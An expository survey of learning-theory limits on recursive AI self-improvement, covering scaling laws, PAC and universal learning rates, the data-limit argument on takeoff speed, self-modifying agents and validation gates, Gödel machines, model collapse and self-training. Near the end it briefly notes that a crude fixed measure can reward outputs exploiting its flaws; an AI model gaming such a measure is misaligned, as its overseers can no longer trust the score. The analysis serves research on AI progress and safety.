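This rate is called *minimax* because it describes the smallest maximum error that any method can achieve. When s is 1, halving the error multiplies the data needed by 2^(1 + d/2), which is 2.8 with one input and 64 with ten. With 100 inputs it is about 2 × 10^15, so learning from raw high-dimensional data looks infeasible unless the function has more structure than smoothness. One such structure is additivity, where the function is a sum of separate contributions from each input. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) cites a later theorem by Stone that additive functions have the one-input rate, so halving the error takes 2.8 times the data however many inputs there are.

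Neural networks do learn from inputs with thousands of dimensions, and their errors fall as power laws, called neural scaling laws, in the amount of data, the number of parameters and the computation. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, suggested that how fast errors fall depends on the data's *intrinsic dimension*, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. Photographs of a cup on a turntable may have a million pixels each, but they vary in only one way, the angle of the cup. Their theory predicts that loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power of about −4/d, where d is the intrinsic dimension.

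In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) proved that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, can achieve a rate of Stone's form with the intrinsic dimension in place of the input dimension. They then trained small language models on three collections of text and code. The measured exponents for data were between 0.1 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. The predictions were not fully independent of the models, because Havrilla and Liao had to estimate the intrinsic dimension of text from the internal representations of a trained network. The estimate also rose from about 16 to 20 when they used a larger network.

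In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues use two statistics of the training text to predict how fast a language model's loss falls with more data. With P tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, the sampling noise in any measured correlation is about 1/√P. Correlations between tokens n places apart weaken as n^(−b), so a model can detect them only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2b)). The avoidable uncertainty about the next token falls as n^(−a) when the model uses n tokens of context, so the avoidable loss should fall as P^(−a/(2b)). From measurements of a and b, they predicted values of a/(2b) of 0.185 for TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI, and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both agreed well with the learning curves of models they trained.

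At these exponents, halving the avoidable loss takes about 42 times as much text for the stories and about 136 times as much for Wikipedia. Havrilla and Liao also used TinyStories but measured an exponent below 0.15, at which halving the loss takes at least 100 times as much data. Differences in models and curve fitting may explain the gap between the two results, but it shows how sensitive data requirements are to small changes in the exponent.

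Such exponents may not limit self-improving AI, because they describe a combination of data and learner, and self-improvement would change the learner. Cagnetta and colleagues write that their results seem to indicate a fundamental limit set by the statistics of the data. But they add that another type of network learns faster than transformers on artificial data with a hierarchical structure, so an undiscovered learning method might have a better exponent on real text too. They also cite work in which choosing the training data carefully beat power-law scaling. Their own tests covered contexts of a few tens of tokens, far from the scale of commercial models.

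### Learning curves for a fixed task

PAC bounds and minimax rates concern the worst case, which can change with the amount of data. In the proof above, the rare points become rarer as ε shrinks. A real task does not change this way when the learner collects more examples.

Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, asked how fast error falls when the source stays fixed. They proved that, apart from trivial cases, every hypothesis class that contains a perfect rule has one of three best possible rates:

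- The error falls exponentially, as e^(−n). Every class with finitely many rules is in this group.
- The error falls as 1/n. Thresholds on a line are an example.
- The error falls to zero, but arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the class contains every possible rule.

No rates in between are possible. The rate is exponential unless someone could keep questioning the learner forever in such a way that, after every answer, both answers to the next question still fit some rule in the class. A more elaborate version of this test separates 1/n from arbitrarily slow rates. Some classes have an exponential rate even though their VC dimension is infinite, which rules out any PAC guarantee.

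Reaching an error of 0.01 per cent takes about twice as many examples as reaching 1 per cent if the error falls exponentially with the number of examples, n, but 100 times as many if it falls as 1/n. Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, extended the theory to classes without a perfect rule and found four possible rates: exponential, almost exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, and arbitrarily slow.

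These theorems give the shape of the learning curve but not the number of examples needed, because the constants depend on the unknown source of the data. In a finite class, the learner must see enough data to expose every flawed rule. Ruling out a rule that is wrong only once in a million cases takes about a million examples, even though the learning rate is exponential. A forecaster would need to know the constants to bound takeoff speed.

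### The data-limit argument against fast takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If a system can supply the effort itself and recalcitrance does not rise, its intelligence grows at least exponentially. Benthall replied in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that prediction is an essential part of intelligence, and that no system can get much better at prediction just by rewriting itself.

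Benthall considers an ideal reasoner that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on data. It can improve its calculations only until they are perfect, and its speed only up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its prior beliefs, because they are by definition whatever it has not learned from data. That leaves better data, which it has to get from the outside world. Benthall concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely if data and hardware become harder to obtain as the system improves, though he does not call the argument decisive.

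His limits on calculation and speed are weak because a system may be very far from both. In his illustration of rising recalcitrance, intelligence eventually grows linearly, but the slope can be arbitrarily steep. The point about data is much stronger, particularly when combined with the PAC lower bound.

The combined argument is that AI research depends on facts that nobody can deduce from what is already known, such as whether a new training method still works in a model a hundred times larger. Each fact is like a rare point that the learner has not seen. More thinking cannot reveal it, because every possible answer fits the existing data equally well. If a round of improvement needs m such facts and the system can obtain at most R of them a day from the world, the round takes at least m/R days, however fast the system thinks.

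If m and R were fixed, this would set a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem would rule out singular growth. The dispute is about whether they are fixed, since a more capable system might need fewer new facts for each round or get them faster.

### Needing fewer examples

One reply is that worst-case bounds are a poor guide to the tasks AI systems actually face. Deep networks can fit random labels on their entire training set, which suggests that their VC dimension, d, is at least about as large as the number of examples, n. The PAC bound on error, which is of order d/n, is then about 1 or more and guarantees nothing. Yet the same networks predict well when trained on real labels. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, take this as a reason to replace worst-case analysis with the average performance of a learner that has a prior.

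This reply shows that a VC dimension can't be directly converted into a speed limit, but real tasks may still need a lot of data. In scaling laws measured on real text, a model needs dozens of times more data to halve its avoidable loss. Compared with a theorem, these laws are weaker evidence about what future learners could do, but better evidence about learners like today's.

The value of a good prior is easier to calculate. Suppose a class contains M rules, one of them perfect. The probability that some rule with an error above ε survives n examples is at most M(1 − ε)^n, so

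n = (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough. With ε and δ both at 0.01, a learner that considers 2^1000 rules needs at most about 70,000 examples. If it already knows enough to narrow them down to 2^10, about 1,150 will do. Each bit of correct prior knowledge saves it 69 examples.

No-free-lunch theorems show that if every possible labelling of the world were equally likely, all learners would do equally badly on unseen cases, and a prior that helped on some problems would hurt on others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) argues that this matters little in practice. Almost all possible labellings are patternless, meaning that no program much shorter than the list of labels could produce them. But the problems people care about share a lot of structure, so a preference for simple rules is useful across many of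 them.

Benthall's claim that a system cannot improve its prior is too strong for the same reason. A system that has worked on many related problems can learn what they have in common and start the next one with a better prior. For the old problems this is learning from data, but for the new one it reduces m. How far it can go depends on how much past experience bears on the new question. (Learners that change their own hypothesis class raise further problems, which the next section takes up.)

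A learner can also choose which examples to see. To find a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, it can test the midpoint, discard half of the range and repeat. This takes seven tests, compared with around 100 random examples. For a precision of ε, the number of examples falls from order 1/ε to order log(1/ε). Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* that such savings depend on the class of rules being learned. There is no comparable gain for intervals, because the interval may be tiny and a test that misses it gives almost no information about where it is. Similarly, finding the one idea that works among 1,000 unrelated ones takes about 500 tests on average, in any order.

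Being able to invent new tests can matter as much as being able to choose among existing ones. Wang and Dughmi describe points on a curve, with a straight line that may separate any single point from the rest. A learner that can ask only about those points may have to check them all. If it can ask about any location in the plane, the number of questions it needs to approximate the line grows only as log(1/ε). An AI that designs its own experiments therefore has an advantage over one that selects from existing records. But *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) notes that exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple classes and favourable kinds of noise, and much of AI research may not meet either condition.

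### When the facts come from slow experiments

Choosing examples cleverly reduces the number of experiments, but it does not always save time. In the threshold search, each test depends on the result of the one before, so if a test takes a month, the seven tests take seven months. Running 100 evenly spaced tests at the same time would give the answer in one month. If ten tests can run at a time, the search takes two rounds. A laboratory with plenty of equipment and slow experiments may do better to test everything at once, even though this uses more examples.

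Simulators offer a larger gain in speed, because they reduce the time per example. If a simulation takes a second instead of an hour, the 42 days in the first row of the table become 17 minutes. This works well when people know the rules of the system exactly, as in chess. It also works for much of AI research, where the object of study is itself a program and a small training run can stand in for a large one, to the extent that results carry over. (Models can also generate their own training data, which has separate limits.)

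Simulation cannot replace experiments when the missing facts are physical, because a simulator contains only what its builders put into it and what follows from that. If nobody knows how a new material ages, a simulation of its ageing is a guess, and checking the guess takes the experiment that the simulator was meant to replace. If the guess is wrong, a learner trained on a million simulated runs will learn the simulator's errors very precisely.

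The other replies apply only in part. A good prior still reduces the number of experiments needed, and a real material may be much easier to learn about than the worst case, but neither makes an individual experiment faster. If a component has to last five years and no faster test is a reliable substitute, even a learner that needs only one example has to wait five years for it. Well-chosen experiments also lose some of their advantage when time, rather than equipment, is scarce.

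So the data-limit argument is strong for improvements that depend on facts about slow physical processes, though the limit there comes more from how long experiments take than from any theorem about sample complexity. The argument is much weaker for software improvements, where computers generate the examples. There R depends mainly on how much computation a laboratory has and how much each experiment uses, and better algorithms can reduce the amount each experiment uses.

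## Learners and programs that change themselves

PAC bounds assume a learner chooses from a fixed hypothesis class. A self-improving system can change that class, for example by adding layers to a network or rewriting the code that trains it. Some theorems about such systems address whether they can still learn after rewriting themselves, and others how many changes a program needs to reach a given level.

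### When self-modification preserves learning

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, studied an agent that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, a numerical score of how well it is doing. Its *reachable* classes are all the hypothesis classes it could arrive at through such changes. A PAC guarantee means that a fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to learn, whatever their source. Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that the agent keeps this guarantee if and only if the capacity of its reachable classes has a finite limit.

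Suppose the agent labels numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative at each one, and every edit raises the polynomial's degree by one. Polynomials of degree k have a VC dimension of k + 1, so each edit also raises the VC dimension by one. If the degree is capped at 30, the VC dimension never exceeds 31, and a fixed number of examples is enough. Without a cap, no fixed number is enough, because the degree can keep rising until the polynomial can fit any labels. For example, a polynomial of degree 149 can fit any labels on 150 examples, including random ones.

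The 2025 version of the theorem limited the VC dimension of each reachable class separately, which is not enough. For example, an agent might be able to reach infinitely many classes that contain one rule each. Every class would have a VC dimension of 0, but the agent would in effect be choosing among all the rules, which together might be able to label any number of points in every way. The revised version in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) limits the VC dimension of all the reachable classes combined.

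If that combined VC dimension is finite, a large enough sample gives a good estimate of the error of every rule the agent could adopt, so no sequence of edits can lead it to a rule that looks good only by chance. If it is infinite, the PAC lower bound of order d/ε applies for arbitrarily large d, and no finite number of examples is enough for every source.

An agent that loses the guarantee may still learn well from the source it actually faces. Bousquet and colleagues found, for example, that some classes of infinite VC dimension can be learned at exponential rates.

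### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that keeps the agent within the limit. It accepts an edit only if the edit passes two gates:

- The new rule's error on a separate validation set is lower than the old rule's by at least 2ε_V + τ.
- The new rule belongs to a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.

Here ε_V is the largest likely gap between validation error and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is a safety margin. Validation error may understate the new rule's true error by up to ε_V and overstate the old rule's by up to ε_V. Subtracting both from the measured improvement leaves a true improvement of at least τ. With high probability, this holds for all accepted edits at once.

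The margin also limits the number of edits. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error of 10 per cent and τ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20 edits. This does not limit how fast the agent makes them. The agent can also raise K as it collects more data, which allows further edits.

With n validation examples and failure probability δ, ε_V is of order √((K + log(1/δ))/n). If K is 1,000, reducing ε_V to one percentage point takes about 10 million examples.

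In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues tested the rule on polynomial classifiers with 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 35 per cent of the labels flipped at random. One agent accepted every increase in degree that did not worsen its fit to the training data, and it ended with a test error of 40.9 per cent. The two-gate agent ended at 35.0 per cent, about what a perfect rule would score on labels this noisy. The experiment illustrates overfitting but hardly tests the guarantee. With the experiment's K of 31 and a constant of 1 in the formula, ε_V would be 75 percentage points, and an edit would have to cut the error by more than 150 points. They set the constant to 0.1, which lowers the requirement to a little over 15 points. The revised version of the paper omits the experiments.

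The rule looks too strict for large neural networks. The 2025 paper suggests letting K grow with the square root of the number of training examples. If each token of text counts as an example and the constant is 1, ten trillion tokens would give a K of about 3 million. The VC dimension of a common type of network with W weights is at most of order W log W, so the cap would allow fewer than 200,000 weights, while large language models have many billions. Wang and colleagues reply that one oversized model may generalise well, but that an agent that expands itself hundreds of times accumulates risk. Their only evidence for this is the small experiment.

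### Why the theorem gives no speed

The theorem assumes that the data are independent draws from one fixed source and that the agent changes one aspect of itself at a time. The two-gate guarantee also requires that any changes the agent makes to the gates preserve the cap.

Wang and colleagues explicitly leave out running time. They prove that moving the agent to a different general-purpose computer leaves the number of examples it needs essentially unchanged. A computer a thousand times faster could greatly affect takeoff speed, but neither it nor a training algorithm that finds the same rule with a tenth of the computation affects whether the agent keeps its guarantee. An agent can keep the guarantee whether it edits itself every second or once a year, and an agent that has lost the guarantee may still improve quickly at the tasks it actually faces. The theorem therefore gives neither an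 upper nor a lower bound on speed.

### Learning how to spend computation

The agent in this theorem searches for proofs without using up any computing resources, but a real system has to decide which computations are worth running. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, makes this decision part of what the agent learns. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she describes *metacognitive agents*, which can act in the world, run any program and observe its output. From these outputs they form beliefs about programs they have not run. They could also use what they learn about computation to improve their own learning algorithm.

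Kosoy wants to prove regret bounds for such agents. *Regret* is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for its environment. If regret after T steps is at most 10√T, for example, the average loss per step is at most 10/√T, which falls to 0.01 after a million steps. Such a guarantee puts a lower bound on how fast the agent learns.

In a contrasting example from Kosoy, an agent gets a reward only if it types a secret password of n bits, and it has to start again after a wrong attempt. Describing this environment takes little more than n bits, and an agent that knows the password needs only n steps. An agent that doesn't know a 40-bit password needs about 550 billion attempts on average, however intelligent it is. If the terminal rejected each wrong bit immediately, the agent would need no more than about 40 attempts. The amount of information a system lacks is therefore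 a poor guide to how long learning will take, which also depends on how much each attempt reveals.

Irreversible mistakes are another difficulty. If one action is fatal in one possible world and the alternative is fatal in another, no learner can guarantee low regret in both. Kosoy's approach assumes that running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent can safely learn about computations and use the results to plan riskier actions in the world.

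Most of this is still a research programme. Kosoy reports a regret analysis for a simpler problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with uncertain rewards. She also hopes to build on existing theorems about automata, machines with a finite number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton with a number of queries polynomial in the automaton's number of states, provided the learner can test inputs and receives a counterexample to each wrong hypothesis. But in 2023 she presented metacognitive agents as a research direction and gave no regret bound for them. She has since sketched a definition of recursive self-improvement for these agents. It requires that they can use what they learn about computations in later learning, but it does not establish that any efficient agent can meet the definition.

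Kosoy contrasts her proposal with logical induction, an existing method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. Its proven guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time, without useful convergence rates. It also learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she considers "astronomically inefficient", whereas a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run.

### Evolution that sees only scores

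A system can also improve without a theory of its own learning, by trying random changes and keeping those that work. Leslie Valiant, who introduced PAC learning, asked which rules evolution could find this way in realistic time. In his model, a rule's fitness is how well its outputs correlate with those of an ideal rule. Each generation produces a limited number of mutated rules and estimates their fitness from random cases. Selection keeps one that does better, or about equally well if none is better. A class of rules is *evolvable* if this process gets close to any ideal rule in the class within a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

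Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that a class is evolvable exactly when a learner can learn it from *correlational statistical queries*. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states both directions of the result. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines such a query as one where the learner proposes a function and finds out roughly how strongly it correlates with the correct labels on average, without seeing any individual example.

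Learning only from scores can be very slow. Suppose there are 50 switches in random positions, and the label shows whether an odd number of switches in some unknown subset are on. Any wrong guess at the subset predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, even if it is wrong about only one switch. The scores therefore don't show how close a guess is, and there are about 10^15 subsets to try. A learner that sees individual examples can treat each one as an equation and solve for the subset from little more than 50 examples. Rules of this kind are efficiently PAC learnable but not evolvable.

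Every evolvable class is also learnable from examples. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013) explains that a learner with examples can always estimate for itself the average scores that evolution relies on. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) showed that the same classes remain evolvable when the ideal rule changes slowly.

Evolvability separates feasible problems from infeasible ones, but it does not give a usable speed. A class still counts as evolvable if the number of generations grows as n^10, which is about 10^17 when n = 50.

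### Chaitin's evolving programs

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin built a toy model that does give rates. In *To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (2010), each organism is a computer program that outputs a whole number, and a larger number means greater fitness. The milestones are values of BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can output. A mutation is a program that takes the current organism and produces a new one, and an n-bit mutation occurs with probability 2^(−n). The table gives the approximate number of mutations needed to reach a fitness of about BB(N), leaving out constant factors.

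| How mutations are chosen | Mutations needed | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| By design, in a good order | N | 100 |
| At random, keeping each improvement | between N² and N³ | 10,000 to 1 million |
| By blind search, from scratch each time | 2^N | 10^30 |

The model works by finding the digits of Ω, the probability that a randomly generated program eventually stops running. Anyone who knows the first N binary digits of Ω can compute a number about as large as BB(N). Each organism in Chaitin's proof contains an estimate of Ω that is too low, and the mutation M_k adds 1/2^k to it. If the new estimate is still below Ω, the mutated program outputs a larger number and replaces the old one. If the estimate is too high, the program never stops and selection rejects it. Applying the mutations in order, starting with M_1, therefore determines one digit of Ω at a time, as in guessing a number by repeatedly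 halving the range.

When mutations are random, M_k appears about once in every k attempts, apart from a logarithmic factor, because specifying k takes only about log k bits. The waits for M_1 to M_N add up to slightly more than N². Mutations that arrive in the wrong order waste time but do no damage. Blind search is much slower because it has to find a complete N-bit program in a single step.

Most of the gain over blind search therefore comes from keeping partial progress. Choosing every mutation by design speeds up the search by only a further factor of about N. But Chaitin's rate for random evolution is only a lower bound on its speed. He could not prove that random evolution is slower than design, and he lists this as an open problem.

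Chaitin does have an upper bound on the speed of design. Each test of a mutation reveals at most one bit about Ω, because Ω's digits can't be compressed, so even the cleverest designer needs about N tests to find N digits. The bound is on the number of tests and, like sample complexity, doesn't limit how long each one takes.

### The halting oracle

No computer can perform the tests in Chaitin's model. Rejecting an estimate that is too high requires determining that the mutated program will never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Chaitin therefore assumes a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a program will stop. The model uses it to compare the fitness of organisms and, in a step Chaitin calls "questionable", to discard mutations that would themselves run forever.

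A real system could only run the program and wait. But BB(N) grows faster than any computable function, so no computable time limit is long enough for every N. The rate of roughly N² therefore doesn't apply to any physical machine, even though the number of mutations is modest.

Giving every program a time limit removes the need for an oracle, so a computer can run this version. *Emergence and algorithmic information dynamics of systems and observers* (2021) describes a result by Abrahão that evolution then reaches n bits of complexity, now measured relative to the time limit, after about n²(log n)² random mutations. The theorem gives the number of mutations, not how long they take to run. If the time limit grows exponentially with n, the total running time may too.

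*Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution* (2017) tested Chaitin's idea on small synthetic and biological examples. Mutations that short programs could generate led to faster adaptation than uniformly random ones. The paper also cites a proof that no system with computable, decidable behaviour can evolve open-endedly. The proof depends on a particular formal definition of open-ended evolution, so it does not show that AI systems on ordinary computers must stop improving.

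### Code edits chosen by tests

The *Gödel machine*, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for improvements. It makes a change only after proving that doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, so it doesn't rely on random mutation or fallible tests. Every change is therefore optimal relative to the machine's axioms and utility function. But the machine may search indefinitely without finding a proof, and some useful changes may be impossible to prove useful.

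Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) prove in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no procedure can decide, for every possible modification, whether it is an improvement. This need not slow self-improvement, because a system only has to find some changes that it can recognise as improvements.

Current systems have replaced proofs with tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to change their code, and scores the results on programming benchmarks. It edits the scaffold around the language model, not the model's weights. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also uses language models to propose changes to programs, and automatic evaluators score the resulting programs.

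A language model's proposals are far from random. If one proposal in ten is useful instead of one in a thousand, the system using the model needs a hundredth as many tests per improvement. In this respect, such a system is closer to Chaitin's designer than to his random evolution. But his theorems don't cover how often a language model's proposals succeed, or how quickly that rate falls as the easy improvements run out.

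These systems can also receive more feedback than a score. A language model can use error messages and failed test cases to diagnose faults, so Feldman's result does not limit it to what evolution can learn. The limit would matter more for a system that received only a total score for each version of its code.

Their tests, unlike Chaitin's oracle, can be wrong. Suppose 100 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and each takes a benchmark of 60 tasks. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 66 per cent by luck alone. A system that keeps the highest scorer would record a 16-point gain without having improved. Wang and colleagues' validation gate addresses this problem, but its formal guarantee can require far more tests than a laboratory could run.

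A benchmark may also measure the wrong ability, since an agent that is good at programming tasks may not be good at producing better agents. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Huxley Gödel Machine therefore estimates how well an agent's descendants will perform, while the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the evaluators evolve alongside the agents. Both still rely on statistical estimates rather than proofs.

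Zhang and colleagues conclude that self-improvement in current systems consistently levels off. Much of their evidence comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 in which language models revised their own answers, in some cases without outside feedback. These experiments are weaker evidence about newer agents that can run their code and check the results.

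## Learning from self-generated data

Like a language model that revises its answers without outside feedback, a model that trains on its own outputs works in a closed loop. It can generate as much training text as its computers allow, so, unlike a learner that depends on outside data, it never runs short of examples. But the text may contain nothing the model has not already learned.

### The data-processing argument

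*Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), measures how many bits of uncertainty about X learning Y removes on average. It is one bit if X is a fair coin toss and Y is the recorded result, and zero if Y has nothing to do with X. According to the *data-processing inequality*, processing Y cannot increase its mutual information with X, even if the processing uses random noise unrelated to X and Y.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to models that train on their own outputs. Let X be the facts that determine the right answers and Zₜ the model after t rounds. The next model depends only on Zₜ and random noise, so

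I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ)

Suppose a model has no information about whether a new alloy melts above 1,000 degrees, and answers yes half the time. Training it on a million of its own answers may make it consistently give one answer, but that answer is no more likely to be right than a coin toss.

The bound changes if each round also includes a signal S from outside, such as the result of an experiment:

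I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ)

The last term is the information that S adds to what the model already holds. If S is a verdict of right or wrong on one answer, it adds at most one bit. For a model that is right half the time, a verdict can carry the full bit. For a model that is right once in 1,000 tries, it carries at most 0.011 bits on average, because almost every verdict is the expected "wrong". A laboratory collecting a million verdicts a day can gain at most a million bits a day with the first model and about 11,000 with the second. This is an upper bound on speed, but nobody knows how many bits a given improvement in AI requires.

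Li and colleagues describe a closed loop from their own work. They trained a model to judge whether other models' replies met certain standards, but the model had to infer the standards and learn from its own earlier judgements. It accepted fewer replies after every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the replies stayed the same.

### Replacing or accumulating data

*Model collapse* is the progressive loss of quality in a series of models that each train on the output of earlier ones. Rare content usually disappears first.

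Estimating an average shows how collapse happens and how keeping old data prevents it. Suppose 100 real measurements give an average with a typical error of 1. The "model" consists of this average and the known spread of the measurements, and it generates 100 synthetic measurements for the next model. If each new set replaces the old one, every round adds a sampling error of the same size, and the typical error grows with the square root of the number of rounds. If the synthetic data accumulate alongside the real data, the sampling error from round n moves the average by only 1/n as much. The squared errors then add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

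| Models trained so far | Error if data are replaced | Error if replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 | 1.28 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.7 | 1.28 |

In the third column, the nth model trains only on 100n synthetic measurements, the same amount of data as in the last column. Its error still grows without limit, though very slowly.

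*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer et al., 2024) proved the same pattern for linear regression. The squared test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when data are replaced, grows with the logarithm of that number when the synthetic sets get larger, and stays below a fixed limit when data accumulate. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) strengthened the result for replaced data by showing that the error diverges with probability one, not just on average.

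Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran experiments that mostly agree with the theory. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on the TinyStories collection. Every series got worse when the data was replaced, while accumulating the data kept the loss level or lowered it. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces, whose error still rose slowly and whose pictures lost details such as glasses.

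Avoiding collapse also falls far short of improving. In the table, the error with accumulated data settles 28 per cent above its starting value. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that a model trained on accumulated data ends up worse than one trained only on real data.

### Zenil's impossibility claim

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) argues that training on self-generated data must end in collapse. In his model, a share α of each round's training data is fresh and real, and the current model generates the rest. If α is zero and the model is flexible enough to overfit, the expected diversity of its outputs, measured by entropy, falls every round. If α shrinks towards zero, its average output drifts from the truth in a random walk. Zenil concludes that a singularity is not near unless AI also searches for the programs or causal mechanisms that produce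 the data.

The random walk requires both the loss of fresh data and noise of the same size in every round. When data accumulate, no fresh real data arrive and the real share of the training set falls towards zero, but the error stays bounded because each round adds less noise than the one before.

Entropy can also fall without a loss of ability. A student who guesses among four options gives more varied answers than one who knows which is correct. Training that makes a model more consistent lowers its entropy, whether the model settles on right answers or wrong ones.

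The claim also does not cover all recursive self-improvement. A laboratory whose AI runs experiments keeps receiving outside data, even if it uses little human text. Zenil exempts tasks whose rules a computer can execute exactly. A revised version of the paper describes the result as narrower than a universal impossibility theorem and does not count self-play or proof checkers as closed loops.

His argument is stronger for open-ended tasks that have no reliable check. He says that in such tasks a learned judge can drift along with the model, and a fixed but crude measure rewards outputs that exploit its flaws.

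### Better answers without new information

A closed loop can improve a model that makes poor use of the information it has. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) studied linear regression with more parameters than examples. The first model learns from noisy labels. Each later model learns from the previous one's predictions on new inputs, without access to the original labels.

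Every round of self-training removes some of the noise that the first model absorbed, but also some of the real signal. If the signal is strong, the noise disappears faster at first. For example, suppose the model has twice as many parameters as training examples, and the signal is concentrated in one direction where the inputs vary 25 times as much as elsewhere. Their formulas can then give an error of 4.1 for the first model, 1.1 after three rounds and 7.9 after 20. The best number of rounds is therefore small, and more rounds undo the gain.

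The early gain does not violate the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information the model's parameters contain about the world, not how accurate its predictions are. The first model already contained the signal, mixed with noise that made its predictions worse.

Language models can also contain good answers that they rarely produce. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) use the term *sharpening* for making such answers more frequent. The model generates many answers to a question, scores them itself and trains on the best. In the main version of their theory, the score is the probability that the original model gives to the whole answer. A model builds its answers one token at a time, so it can easily calculate this probability for a finished answer but may have trouble finding the most probable answer.

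Choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step, in tests with seven models and six tasks. This works only where a model's more probable answers are also more likely to be correct. If its most probable answer is a common misconception, sharpening (shifting the model toward its most probable answers) makes it repeat the misconception more often.

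Sharpening also has a fixed end point. Once the model nearly always gives the original model's most probable answer, another round changes almost nothing because the target is the same.

### An answer that appears once in 1,000 tries

The cost of sharpening depends on the *coverage coefficient*, which Huang and colleagues define as

C = average over questions of 1 / p(best answer)

where p(best answer) is the probability that the original model produces its own most probable answer in a single try. Suppose this probability is 1 in 1,000 for every question, that the most probable answer is also the correct one, and that the model spreads the rest of its probability over many wrong answers that are each even rarer. Then C is 1,000. The correct answer takes 1,000 tries to appear on average, and about 4,600 tries to appear with 99 per cent confidence. After successful sharpening, the model gives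 it on most single tries.

The average is dominated by questions whose best answer the model rarely finds. If the model finds the best answer once in 2 tries on half of the questions, and once in 1,000 tries on the other half, C is still 501.

Huang and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their probabilities needs at least on the order of

C × log M / ε²

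samples, apart from a logarithmic factor. Here M is the number of models among which the learner chooses, and ε is the share of questions on which it may fail. If the best answers become ten times rarer, the learner needs about ten times as many samples, though, as with the PAC bounds, the time this takes depends on the computers. They also showed that sampling many answers, keeping the most probable and training on it nearly achieves this bound.

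A method that takes more samples on harder questions reduces the factor 1/ε² to 1/ε. Another explores by deliberately trying answers that the original model would seldom give, which removes the dependence on coverage for some classes of models.

### Why better models learn more per round

A *verifier*, such as a test suite or a proof checker, can pick out correct answers even if the model assigns them low probability. *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses a training loop that uses a verifier. In every round, the model answers each of n questions once, the verifier discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest.

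A model with accuracy x has about nx answers accepted, so a better model gets more training data from the same number of questions. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the theory guarantees with high probability that accuracy after the next round is at least

1 − γ − k / √(nx)

where γ allows for a small share of unusually hard questions and k collects the other constants. With n = 10,000, k = 20 and γ = 0.02, a model that starts at 10 per cent has 1,000 answers accepted, and the guarantee for the next round is 35 per cent. It then rises to 64, 73 and 75 per cent, where it levels off.

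A model that starts at 4 per cent has only 400 answers accepted, so the formula gives a number below zero, which guarantees nothing. With 40,000 questions per round, the same model would reach at least 48 per cent after one round, and the guarantee would eventually level off at 87 per cent.

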